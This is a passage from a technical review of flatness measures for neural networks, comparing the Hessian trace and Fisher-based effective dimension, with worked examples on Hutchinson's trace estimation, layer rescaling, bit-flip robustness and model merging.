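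Negative eigenvalues can also make the trace misleading, because they cancel positive ones. If $H$ has eigenvalues 500 and $-500$, the trace is zero. Noise raises the loss along one direction and lowers it along the other, so the average loss hardly changes even though the network is sensitive in both. A small trace therefore shows flatness only where negative eigenvalues are negligible, as they are at a minimum.

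### When the quadratic approximation fails

The formula assumes that the curvature stays about the same over the distance the noise covers. For example, the one-parameter loss $1-e^{-500w^2}$ has curvature 1,000 at its minimum, but its value never exceeds 1. With $\sigma=0.01$, the exact expected rise is 0.047, close to the predicted 0.05. With $\sigma=0.1$, the exact expected rise is 0.70, but the formula predicts 5. The formula can also underestimate the rise. The loss $w^4$ has zero curvature at its minimum, so the formula predicts no rise, but noise raises the loss by $3\sigma^4$ on average. In ReLU networks, noise can switch units on or off, and the second derivatives at the starting point do not include the effect of the switch.

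Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on fine-tuned networks, averaging the loss over 100 noise draws, and found errors below 3%. The range of $\sigma$ over which the formula is accurate depends on the network. Their ResNet-34 image classifiers, trained with standard fine-tuning on six datasets, had traces from 3,629 to 28,607. At $\sigma=0.01$, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.18 for the smallest trace and 1.43 for the largest. The largest trace is for a task with five classes, where uniform guessing gives a loss of only 1.61, so a quadratic formula may well be inaccurate there. A simple check is to double $\sigma$, which should quadruple the measured rise if the formula holds.

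With larger noise, the average rise in loss becomes a different measure from the trace. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add noise in proportion to each weight's size and divide the average rise by $\sigma^2$. This measure doesn't change when ReLU layers are rescaled, and it tends to half the correspondingly scaled trace as $\sigma$ goes to zero. They trained many versions of each network and looked at pairs in which one version had both the lower sharpness and the lower weight norm. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, that version had the larger generalisation gap in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness by the trace, but in only 3.4% when they used noise of $\sigma=0.5$, which changes a typical weight by about half its size. Replacing the trace with the largest eigenvalue made less difference than increasing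 the noise, giving 33.0% at the infinitesimal scale and 6.0% at the large one. When they replaced the weight norm with the size of the network's outputs, the trace did almost as well as large noise (4.1% against 1.5%).

### Hutchinson's estimator

Like the Fisher matrix, the Hessian of a large network is too big to store. Hutchinson's method, which can also help to estimate the log-determinant in ED, gives the trace without building the matrix:

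1. Draw a vector $v$ with one entry per weight, each $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss by backpropagation, and keep the record of the calculation.
3. Form the single number $g^\top v$ and differentiate it with respect to the weights, treating $v$ as constant. The result is $Hv$.
4. Compute $v^\top Hv$.
5. Repeat with new vectors and average the results.

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, an open-source tool for such calculations, put the cost of step 3 at about one ordinary backpropagation. The method works because

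$$v^\top Hv=\sum_iH_{ii}+\sum_{i\ne j}H_{ij}v_iv_j.$$

The first sum is exactly the trace, since $v_i^2=1$. The second is random with mean zero, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[v^\top Hv\big]=2\sum_{i\neq j}H_{ij}^2.$$

The matrix $H$ with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$ has trace 5. If the two signs in $v$ agree, $v^\top Hv=2+3+2=7$. If they differ, $v^\top Hv=2+3-2=3$. The mean is 5 and the variance is 4, which matches the formula's $2(1^2+1^2)=4$. Averaging $m$ draws divides the variance by $m$, so the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.2.

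With random signs, every draw gives the exact trace of a diagonal matrix, as *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (2026) points out. Gaussian vectors also give the right mean, but in the example the variance of their estimate is 30. According to *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023), random signs give the lowest variance of all vectors with independent entries.

### Settings that change the answer

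The number of random vectors needed depends on the spectrum of $H$. If $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, the variance of one draw is at most $(2-2/d)(\mathrm{tr}\,H)^2$ (*Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation*, 2023). The worst case is a single non-zero eigenvalue whose eigenvector spreads evenly over all the weights. One draw then has a standard deviation of 141% of the trace. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) uses 100 draws, which would leave a standard error of 14% in this case. With 1,000 equal non-zero eigenvalues, the standard deviation of one draw is at most 4.5% of the trace. If the estimates from two halves of the draws differ by as much as the estimates for the networks being compared, there are too few draws.

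Halving the error takes four times as many vectors. A variant called Hutch++ first computes the contribution of the dominant directions and uses random vectors only for the remainder, which suits the uneven spectra of trained classifiers. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025) shows that halving the error of Hutch++ takes only about twice as many vectors.

Small batches add another source of error. *FIT* (Zandonati, Pol and colleagues, 2022) reports the variance of single estimates relative to the trace on ImageNet networks. For ResNet-50 it was 6.9 with batches of 32 images and 48 with batches of 8. At 6.9, a standard error of 10% takes about 690 draws. The relative variance for a fixed matrix without negative eigenvalues cannot exceed 2, so much of the variance must come from differences between batches or from negative curvature. For MobileNet-V2 with batches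 of 16, two runs gave variances of about 10 and a third gave 5,092, which the published average leaves out. An estimate that shifts when the batch size changes needs more data. Trace estimates can be averaged over batches if each batch is weighted by its size.

The network should normally be in evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity with statistics from the current batch. If the same images and the same $v$ give two different answers, dropout is active. If the loss on one image depends on the other images in its batch, batch normalisation is in the wrong mode. Training with batch normalisation also affects the trace. On CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues found that removing it lowered the trace of a 20-layer ResNet but raised the traces of 32-layer and 38-layer ResNets.

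A trace can cover the whole network or one layer. The layer traces add up to the full trace, so a mismatch beyond sampling error suggests that one calculation omits some parameters, such as biases. A single vector $v$ that covers the whole network gives estimates for all the layers at once, but the Hessian's cross-layer terms then add noise to each layer's estimate. Setting $v$ to zero outside the layer of interest removes that noise.

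Dividing by the number of parameters gives the average curvature per weight. Whether to divide depends on the disturbance. If every weight receives noise of the same $\sigma$, the expected rise depends on the trace itself. If only the total squared change $\|\delta\|^2$ of a layer with $d_l$ weights is known, and its direction is random, then

$$\delta^\top H_l\,\delta\approx\|\delta\|^2\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,H_l}{d_l}.$$

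HAWQ, a method for choosing how coarsely to round each layer's weights, therefore multiplies the divided trace by the squared rounding error. Dividing the trace by the number of weights can reverse the ranking of layers. A layer with 1,000 weights and a trace of 100 has less total curvature than one with 100,000 weights and a trace of 1,000, but ten times as much per weight. If a ranking follows layer size, it's worth checking whether the calculation divided the trace.

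### Training against corrupted weights

Hardware faults and attackers can flip bits in a stored weight. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds an estimate of the Hessian trace to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average trace of five networks from 3,809 to 2,730 with no loss of accuracy.

They then flipped bits one at a time and counted the weights where a single flip could cut accuracy by more than a tenth. The share of such fragile weights fell from 48.3% to 38.8% in a small digit classifier and from 40.1% to 33.6% in a CIFAR-10 ResNet18. On ImageNet, an attack that picked the most damaging bits needed 31 flips instead of 13 to bring ResNet18 down to 0.1% accuracy. Training took four to six times as much computation for the digit classifier and ten times as much for CIFAR-10. Applying the method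 only to the last layers reduced the computation to 1.18 times for an ImageNet ResNet50.

The noise formula does not explain these gains. Flipping the most important exponent bit turns a weight of 0.002 into about $6.8\times10^{35}$, and no quadratic approximation holds over a change that large. Pranto and colleagues recognise that bit-flips are not small changes. They found that HERO, a training method that targets small, bounded changes, lowered the share of fragile weights only from 48.3% to 47.0%. It is also unclear which part of the spectrum their own method penalises. They describe it as using the 50 largest eigenvalues, but the printed algorithm computes each "eigenvalue" from a random vector, so it produces Hutchinson estimates.

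### Ranking layers for model merging

Merging combines two language models by mixing their weights, without further training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, merge a base model with a reasoning model that writes long solutions, aiming for short solutions that are still correct. If $\delta_l$ is the difference between the two models in layer $l$, the merged layer is the base layer plus $\lambda_l\delta_l$. They score each layer by

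$$\mathrm{tr}(H_l)\,\|\delta_l\|^2$$

and give layers with higher scores a larger $\lambda_l$. They estimate the traces with 16 sign vectors on sequences of random tokens, which takes under 40 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

The best merged model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for the reasoning model and 45.6% for the best rival merging method. Its answers averaged 2,126 tokens, 59.7% fewer than the reasoning model's. The paper also highlights a reduction of 93.1%, but in that setting accuracy is close to the base model's 29.8%.

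The trace accounts for only part of the improvement. Weighting layers by the trace alone raised the accuracy of two existing merging methods by 1.7 and 1.1 percentage points, and including the size of the weight change added another 2.7 and 1.9. Yu and colleagues added the size of the change only after the trace, so the results do not show how well it would work without the trace.

The score also depends on doubtful assumptions. It omits the division by $d_l$, which is harmless only if all layers have the same number of weights. It also treats $\delta_l$ as a random direction, though training may have moved the weights in unusually steep or flat directions. Yu and colleagues state this second assumption and use it to avoid building the Hessian, but they need neither the assumption nor the full Hessian. Setting $v=\delta_l$ in Hutchinson's steps gives $\delta_l^\top H_l\delta_l$ directly,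 with one Hessian-vector product per layer instead of 16.

The derivation also expands the loss around the base model and neglects the gradient there. But there is no reason to expect the base model to be near a minimum of the loss on random tokens, so the gradient may be large and the trace may include negative eigenvalues. An expansion around the base model also suggests giving sensitive layers less of the change, whereas the method gives them more. Giving them more makes sense for staying close to the reasoning model, but then the curvature should be measured around the reasoning model.

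### What a sum can hide

Rounding and merging both change nearly every weight a little. The Hessian trace sums the curvature over all directions, so it suits rounding, and it suits merging to the extent that the changes point in no special direction. Each direction then contributes to the expected increase in loss in proportion to its curvature, and many mildly curved directions can matter as much as one sharply curved direction. The trace does not distinguish between these two cases. The table compares two quadratic losses, each with 1,000 parameters and a trace of 1,000.

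| | One eigenvalue of 1,000, the rest zero | 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise, $\sigma=0.01$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the rise (Gaussian noise) | 0.071 | 0.002 |
| Largest rise from a step of length 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.00045 |
| Sum of squared eigenvalues | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Random noise does the same average damage to both, but a step in the worst direction does a thousand times more damage to the first. The largest eigenvalue is the relevant measure for a worst-case disturbance, as *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) explains.

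The sum of squared eigenvalues, $\mathrm{tr}\,H^2$, also separates the two cases. It takes almost no extra work because it is the average of $\|Hv\|^2$, and Hutchinson's method already computes $Hv$. It also reveals cancellation. Eigenvalues of 500 and $-500$ have a trace of zero, but their squares add up to 500,000. For this quantity, $Hv$ must be computed on the full dataset. *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* warns that applying each batch's Hessian twice and averaging does not give $H^2v$.

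### From weight sensitivity to input sensitivity

The trace measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, not to changes in the input, such as noise in a photograph. A network can react strongly to one kind of change and weakly to the other. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) extends an earlier proof that a low trace limits input sensitivity under certain conditions.

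The proof uses the squared-error loss $\tfrac12\|f-y\|^2$ and a network that fits its $n$ training examples exactly. With no errors left, the Hessian reduces to its Gauss-Newton part, so

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $J$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $Wx$, the derivative with respect to $W$ has size $\|J\|_F\|x\|$, and the derivative with respect to $x$ is $JW$. Both contain $J$, so a bound on one limits the other:

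$$\|\nabla_xf\|_2\;\le\;\frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_Wf\|_F.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. Averaging over the examples and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|_2\;\le\;\|W\|_2\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,H}.$$

The bound depends on the size of the first-layer weights as well as the trace. Suppose a network has output $bwx$, with $w$ in the first layer, and fits the single example $x=1$, $y=6$. With $b=6$ and $w=1$, the trace is $b^2+w^2=37$ and the bound is 6.1, just above the true input sensitivity of 6. With $b=1$ and $w=6$, the function and the trace are the same, but the bound is 36.5. A high trace also doesn't imply high input sensitivity. If the target is 0, then $b=10$ and $w=0$ fit the example with a trace of 100, but the input sensitivity is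 0.

Chen and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that adds up the sensitivity to every layer's inputs and includes every layer's weights. They trained 100 networks for each of several combinations of architecture and dataset. The first-layer bound sometimes correlated negatively with the sensitivity it limits, but the all-layer bound correlated positively in every combination. The trace also correlated more strongly with input sensitivity than with the generalisation gap.

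With cross-entropy, large weights can make the predictions so confident that the trace becomes tiny. Chen and colleagues therefore used squared error to compute sharpness for 181 pretrained vision transformers, although the networks had been trained on cross-entropy. They also adjusted sharpness for the size of the weights and input sensitivity for the size of the inputs. Flatter networks then tended to be less sensitive to their inputs, except for clusters of MobileViT and FastViT models. Chen and colleagues found no such correlation without these adjustments.

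## Why the two measures agree or disagree

ED and the Hessian trace can disagree for four reasons. ED uses the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian, the two measures combine eigenvalues differently, ED discards the overall size of the matrix, and global ED covers untrained weights, whereas researchers compute the trace at trained ones.

### How far apart F, H and C can be

The Fisher matrix $F$, the Hessian $H$ and the gradient covariance $C$ are equal when the model's predictions match the data. Thomas and colleagues bound the distance between them when the predictions don't match. Let $p_k(x)$ be the model's probability for class $k$ and $q_k(x)$ the true frequency, as before. The bounds use the chi-squared divergence,

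$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k\frac{(q_k-p_k)^2}{p_k},$$

which becomes very large when the model gives a tiny probability to a label that occurs. The bounds are

$$\|F-H\|^2\le\beta_1\chi^2,\qquad \|F-C\|^2\le\beta_2\chi^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The constants are upper limits on averages under the model's own labels: $\beta_1$ for $\|\nabla^2\log p\|^2$ and $\beta_2$ for $\|gg^\top\|^2$.

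The proof is short. $F$ and $H$ average the same second derivatives, but $F$ weights the labels by $p_k$ and $H$ by $q_k$, so every entry of $F-H$ is an average of $(p_k-q_k)$ times a second derivative. Dividing the first factor by $\sqrt{p_k}$, multiplying the second by it and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\chi^2$ times $\beta_1$. The same steps with $gg^\top$ give the bound for $C$. (For the distance between $C$ and $H$, the paper prints the constant $\beta_1+\beta_2$, which omits a cross term. Twice that constant is safe.)

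$\chi^2$ can be large even when the loss is low. If each training example has one label and the model gives that label probability $p$, then $\chi^2$ is the average of $1/p-1$, while the loss is the average of $-\log p$. The table compares two binary classifiers with 1,000 training examples. Its last column assumes that the gradients of the model's score for different examples are equally long and at right angles to each other.

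| Probability of the correct label | Loss | $\chi^2$ | $\|F-C\|/\|F\|$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.985 on every example | 0.0148 | 0.015 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 on 999 examples, one millionth on the other | 0.0148 | 1,000 | 32 |

The two losses are equal, but one misfitted example raises $\chi^2$ by a factor of more than 60,000 and dominates $C$. The bound is also loose. For the classifier with the misfitted example, it is about 1,000 times the actual distance between $F$ and $C$, so a large $\chi^2$ doesn't prove that the matrices differ much.

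A small $\chi^2$ does not guarantee that $C$ and $F$ are similar in size either, because the bounds limit only the absolute distance between them. In the evenly fitted classifier, $\chi^2$ is only 0.015, yet $C$ is 67 times smaller than $F$. The distance between them is still small because both matrices are close to zero.

In ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, $F$ and $H$ have the same trace. If ED is computed from $F$ rather than $C$, any disagreement between ED and the Hessian trace on these networks must come from something other than a difference between the traces of the two matrices.

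### Adding eigenvalues or their logarithms

Suppose now that $F=H$, and leave out trace normalisation for the moment. The trace adds up the eigenvalues $\lambda$, and the log-determinant adds up $\log(1+\kappa\lambda)$. For positive $x$, $\log(1+x)$ lies between $x-x^2/2$ and $x$, so

$$\kappa\,\mathrm{tr}\,F-\frac{\kappa^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,F^2\;\le\;\log\det(I+\kappa F)\;\le\;\kappa\,\mathrm{tr}\,F.$$

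When every $\kappa\lambda$ is far below 1, the log-determinant is almost exactly $\kappa$ times the trace, so the two measures rank networks the same way. With 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.00001 and $\kappa=868$, the log-determinant is 8.64 and $\kappa\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$ is 8.68. But in this case the data cannot resolve any single direction, so the log-determinant is not a count of active directions.

The trace and the log-determinant diverge once directions become resolvable. If $F$ has 1,000 eigenvalues equal to 1, $\kappa\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$ is 868,000 and the log-determinant is 6,767. Doubling $F$ then doubles the trace but adds only about $\log 2=0.69$ per direction to the log-determinant.

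In a realistic spectrum, the two measures mostly reflect different eigenvalues. A spectrum with 1,000 eigenvalues at each of 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 imitates the long tail that Bauer and colleagues measured. Its largest 1,000 eigenvalues contribute 90% of the trace but only 39% of the log-determinant at $\kappa=868$.

If the eigenvalues of two networks are sorted from largest to smallest, and each eigenvalue of the first network is at least as large as its counterpart in the second, then the first network's trace and log-determinant are also at least as large. These two unnormalised measures can therefore give opposite rankings only if each network has the larger eigenvalue at some position in the order.

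### What normalisation reverses

Trace normalisation removes even that guarantee. The next table compares three spectra with 100 parameters each, still with $F=H$ and $\kappa=868$. The middle column shows ED without normalisation.

| Eigenvalues | Trace | $\log\det(I+\kappa F)/\log\kappa$ | ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 0.1 | 10 | 66.1 | 100.0 |
| 100 at 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 100.0 |
| 10 at 10, 90 at 0 | 100 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

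The spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10 has ten times the trace of the one with a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1, but less than a seventh of its ED. The logarithm alone is enough to cause this reversal, because it makes a hundred resolved directions add up to more than ten stronger ones. The middle column, which leaves out normalisation, already has the same order as ED.

When the even spectrum has a hundred eigenvalues of 0.001, normalisation does cause the reversal. Without it, the effective dimension is 9.2 for the even spectrum and 13.4 for the concentrated one, so it ranks them the same way as the traces. Normalisation raises the even spectrum's effective dimension to 100, although its directions are barely detectable with this amount of data.

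The measures can still agree after normalisation if sensitivity both grows and becomes more even. Memorising random labels probably has both effects, judging by the Fisher spectra that Bauer and colleagues measured after shuffling the labels.

A Hessian measure that also divides by the trace should behave more like ED. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose the negative of the Rényi entropy

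$$\frac{1}{1-a}\log\sum_i\Big(\frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}\,H}\Big)^{a},$$

where $a$ is a positive constant other than 1. For $r$ equal eigenvalues and the rest zero, the entropy is $\log r$ whatever $a$ is. It is therefore 4.6 for both even spectra in the table and 2.3 for the concentrated one, the same order as ED.

However, the two research groups draw opposite conclusions from an even spectrum. Zhang, Sun and Liu argue that an even Hessian spectrum goes with good generalisation and report a strong correlation. Abbas and colleagues associate good generalisation with low local ED, which at a fixed number of parameters means an uneven Fisher spectrum. Both findings may hold in their own experiments, because Zhang, Sun and Liu measure one layer's Hessian and Abbas and colleagues approximate the empirical Fisher of the whole network. But if $F=H$ and both measures use the same weights, the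 two rules make opposite predictions for spectra like those in the table.

### Untrained weights and growing confidence

Global ED depends on the architecture, the inputs and the region of weights, but not on the labels or the result of training. If we train the same network once on correct labels and once on shuffled ones, its global ED is identical in both cases, while the Hessian trace at the trained weights can differ greatly. Global ED therefore can't track the trace across training runs of one architecture.

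Local ED removes this difference in place, but it can still miss a large effect of training, which is growing confidence. Consider a classifier with two classes whose raw score, or logit, is $z$, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $J$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights, then

$$F=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(1-p)\,JJ^\top\big].$$

If the logit $z$ rises from 2 to 6 on every input while the gradients $J$ stay fixed, the predicted probability $p$ rises from 0.881 to 0.998 and $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.105 to 0.00247. The trace of $F$ therefore falls 43-fold. ED does not change, because every entry of $F$ shrinks by the same factor and normalisation cancels it.

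If confidence grows more on some inputs than on others, ED changes as well as the trace. Suppose two inputs have equally long gradients at right angles, and only one input's logit rises to 6. The trace roughly halves, and ED falls from 2.0 to 1.65 at $\kappa=868$. When the other logit also reaches 6, ED returns to 2.0 and the trace falls further.

In a real network, the gradients rarely stay fixed. For example, tripling the logits by tripling the last layer's weights leaves that layer's own gradients unchanged but triples those of the earlier layers, so the earlier layers' entries in $F$ gain a factor of nine. Their part of the trace therefore falls only 4.7-fold. Because the trace shrinks unevenly across layers, ED can change too.

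Logistic regression comes closest to the calculation, because its logit gradients are the inputs and $F=H$ everywhere. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, trained such a model on handwritten digits with three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. From the weakest to the strongest penalty, validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94.08%, and the mean Hessian eigenvalue rose from 0.0132 to 0.0171. The model has 7,850 parameters, so its trace rose from about 104 to 134. The more accurate model was sharper because the penalty kept its weights small and its predictions less certain. The gain in accuracy is small, but Granziol found the same pattern in several kinds of neural network, using other Hessian measures where negative eigenvalues could distort the trace.

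Convolutional networks show the same dependence on confidence. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives an exact Hessian trace for convolutional weights under global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image. The formula contains the factor $\sum_kp_k(1-p_k)$. With ten classes, this factor is 0.9 when all classes are equally likely and about 0.02 when one has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest.

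A badly overfitted network can look arbitrarily flat if its predictions are confident enough. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, construct networks that fit any labels on $n$ evenly spaced points, with a logit of size $m$ whose sign matches the label at every point. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most of order $(n^2m+1)e^{-m}$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows, even if the labels are random. This cannot happen with squared error, because every network that fits noisy labels exactly is sharp. Qiao and Wang also prove, under further assumptions, that flat solutions generalise well where their predictions stay uncertain.

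ED cannot vanish as a network becomes more confident, because normalisation always restores the trace to $d$. This makes ED better for comparing networks that differ only in confidence, but it also means that ED doesn't show when a confident network's loss has become less sensitive to its weights.

### Rescaling the layers

A ReLU network computes the same function if we multiply the weights of one layer by a constant $c$ and divide those of the next layer by $c$. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, show how this changes the Hessian:

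$$H\;\to\;DHD,\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}I/c&0\\0&cI\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the two layers originally contribute $T_1$ and $T_2$ to the trace, the new trace is $T_1/c^2+c^2T_2$. With $T_1=T_2=1$ and $c=10$, it rises from 2 to 100.01. A large enough $c$ can make any minimum with $T_2>0$ arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions, and therefore its generalisation. In deeper networks, Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

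Rescaling can reduce the trace no further than $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$, reached at $c^2=\sqrt{T_1/T_2}$. The argument therefore shows that sharp networks can generalise, but not that flat networks can fail to generalise. Qiao and Wang's overconfident networks show that this can also happen.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 1,990 for a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. Scaling the network up lowered the eigenvalue to 505, and scaling it down raised it to 7,936, with no effect on robustness. Both changes are close to fourfold, as the formula predicts for a scaling factor of two.

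The Fisher matrix transforms in the same way, to $DFD$, so rescaling can change ED too. A schematic matrix with one eigenvalue of 1 in each of two layers has an ED of 2.0 at $\kappa=868$. Rescaling with $c=10$ changes the eigenvalues to 0.01 and 100, and ED falls to 1.1 because normalisation pushes the smaller eigenvalue below the threshold.

An actual network behaves similarly. Let one ReLU unit produce the output $b\max(0,a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$ in a regression with noise of variance 1. Set $a_2=0$ and let $x_1$ always be positive, so that the unit stays on. If both inputs have a mean square of 1 and their product averages zero, these three settings compute the same function:

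| $a_1$ | $b$ | Trace | ED, $\kappa=868$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 200 | 2.12 |

Rescaling in either direction raises the trace, but it lowers the effective dimension (ED) in one direction and barely changes it in the other. $F$ has rank 2 in every row, so all three EDs would converge to 2 with unlimited data.

The scale invariance that Berezniuk et al. and Abbas et al. attribute to ED covers only changes that multiply the whole Fisher matrix by one factor. Rescaling one layer against another also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes ED.

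ED is not invariant to such rescaling, although the description-length formula it came from is. The volume $\int\sqrt{\det F}\,d\theta$ in Rissanen's formula stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, because the change in the determinant cancels the change in $d\theta$. The box-counting version adds the identity matrix to $F$, which breaks the cancellation because the identity does not transform along with $F$. Granziol raises a similar objection to a Bayesian measure built from the log-determinant of the Hessian. That measure is invariant only if the weight penalty changes along with the weights, but in practice the penalty stays fixed.

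### Replies to the rescaling argument

The rescaling argument applies when researchers use the Hessian trace to predict generalisation, which rescaling cannot change. It does not affect the trace as a measure of sensitivity to weight noise. If hardware adds an error of the same size to every weight, the setting $a_1=10$, $b=0.1$ is more fragile than $a_1=b=1$ because the error is large compared with $b$, so its larger trace is correct.

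Granziol replies that rescaling changes gradients as much as Hessians, yet nobody concludes that gradient descent is useless. In practice people choose one parameterisation and keep it, so the measures might still predict generalisation. This defence is fair when comparing networks from similar training runs, but weaker when the runs differ in weight decay or optimiser, since either can change the balance between layers.

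Cheng and colleagues instead correct the measure by multiplying the Hessian on both sides by the size of the weights, so that its trace becomes $\sum_iw_i^2H_{ii}$. Rescaling multiplies $w_i^2$ and divides $H_{ii}$ by the same factor, so this weighted trace is 2 for all three settings of the ReLU unit.

Cheng and colleagues warn that a measure invariant to rescaling can still change under other changes to the network that preserve its function. For example, a ReLU unit whose incoming and outgoing weights both equal 1 computes the same function as two units whose four weights all equal $1/\sqrt2$. If the input is positive with a mean square of 1, the weighted trace is 2 for the single unit and 1 for the pair.

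*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses two other corrected measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness. The Fisher–Rao norm is $\theta^\top F\theta$, which equals 4 for all three settings of the ReLU unit. A version of relative flatness in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) uses only the last layer's weights $W$ and inputs $\phi$:

$$\|W\|^2\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\Big(1-\sum_kp_k^2\Big)\|\phi(x)\|^2\Big].$$

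Multiplying $W$ and dividing $\phi$ by the same constant leaves this unchanged. But the expression in round brackets equals $\sum_kp_k(1-p_k)$, the same confidence factor as in the convolutional formula. In a two-class network, tripling $W$ so that every logit goes from 2 to 6 lowers both relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm by a factor of 4.7 without changing any predicted label. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* acknowledges this weakness of relative flatness.

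Rényi sharpness avoids the problem by treating each layer separately. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies its block of the Hessian by one factor, and dividing the block by its trace removes that factor. Normalizing the Fisher matrix separately for each layer would make ED invariant to the same rescaling, but ED would no longer reflect how sensitive the layers are relative to one another. It could also still change when single units within a layer are rescaled, which a ReLU network allows.

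### Measuring curvature with the Fisher matrix

A more ambitious proposal is to measure the Hessian in units set by the Fisher matrix. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, define Riemannian sharpness as

$$S_R=\mathrm{tr}\big(F^{-1}H\big).$$

At a minimum, any smooth, invertible change of parameters transforms $F$ and $H$ in the same way, and the changes cancel inside the trace. This covers far more than layer rescaling, but the measure has two basic problems. $F$ must be invertible, whereas the rescaling symmetry itself gives a ReLU network's $F$ a zero eigenvalue almost everywhere. And if $F=H$, then $S_R$ equals the number of parameters, whatever the network has learned. Writing

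$$S_R=d+\mathrm{tr}\big(F^{-1}(H-F)\big)$$

shows that $S_R$ differs from $d$ only through the mismatch between $F$ and $H$. It is therefore closer to a test of how well the predictions fit than to a measure of flatness.

In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonals of $H$ and $F$ and add a small constant $\delta$ to avoid dividing by zero, which gives $\sum_iH_{ii}/(F_{ii}+\delta)$. They report that this estimate is not exactly invariant under layer rescaling, and they attribute this to re-estimating $F$ after rescaling. The constant is a more likely cause, because rescaling divides $H_{ii}$ and a fresh estimate of $F_{ii}$ by the same number, so their ratio would stay the same if $\delta$ were zero.

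The published values also suggest that the constant $\delta$ mattered. Across three batch sizes on each of two datasets, the estimated $S_R$ was always between about 430 and 500 times the Hessian trace, so it adds little information beyond the trace. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the nearly constant ratio to a nearly uniform Fisher matrix, but a dominant $\delta$ would have the same effect.

The two measures disagreed in a comparison of optimisers on CIFAR-10. The network trained with Adam had a lower $S_R$ than the one trained with stochastic gradient descent (227,000 against 386,000) but a higher Hessian trace (1,158 against 826). Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 79.4% against 80.3%, so the Hessian trace ranked the networks as the flatness hypothesis predicts. The paper's generalisation bound does not resolve this disagreement. As printed, it has $S_R$ in the denominator and becomes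 smaller as sharpness rises, although the text says that flatter minima generalise better.

Two other approaches build in invariance. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all rescaled or reordered versions of a network as one point and defines flatness on the resulting space. Muta and Imaizumi point out that any smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves the local learning coefficient unchanged, because it multiplies small volumes only by bounded factors. But the coefficient is a rate in the limit of small loss differences, so it doesn't measure how many directions $n$ observations resolve or how much damage noise of a given size does.

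### When to expect agreement

The table assumes that $F=H$ unless it says otherwise, and that ED is the local, trace-normalised version except where it names another.

| Situation | Hessian trace | ED | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every $\kappa\lambda$ far below 1, without trace normalisation | Proportional to the log-determinant | Log-determinant nearly equals $\kappa\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$ | Same ranking |
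| Sensitivity grows and becomes more even | Rises | Rises | Same direction |
| Sensitivity grows but concentrates in a few directions | Rises | Falls | Opposite directions |
| Every input gains confidence equally, with fixed logit gradients | Falls | Unchanged | None |
| One ReLU layer grows and the next shrinks to compensate | Can rise without limit | Can rise or fall | Unpredictable, though the function is the same |
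| One architecture, trained on different labels | Can differ greatly | Global ED is identical | None |
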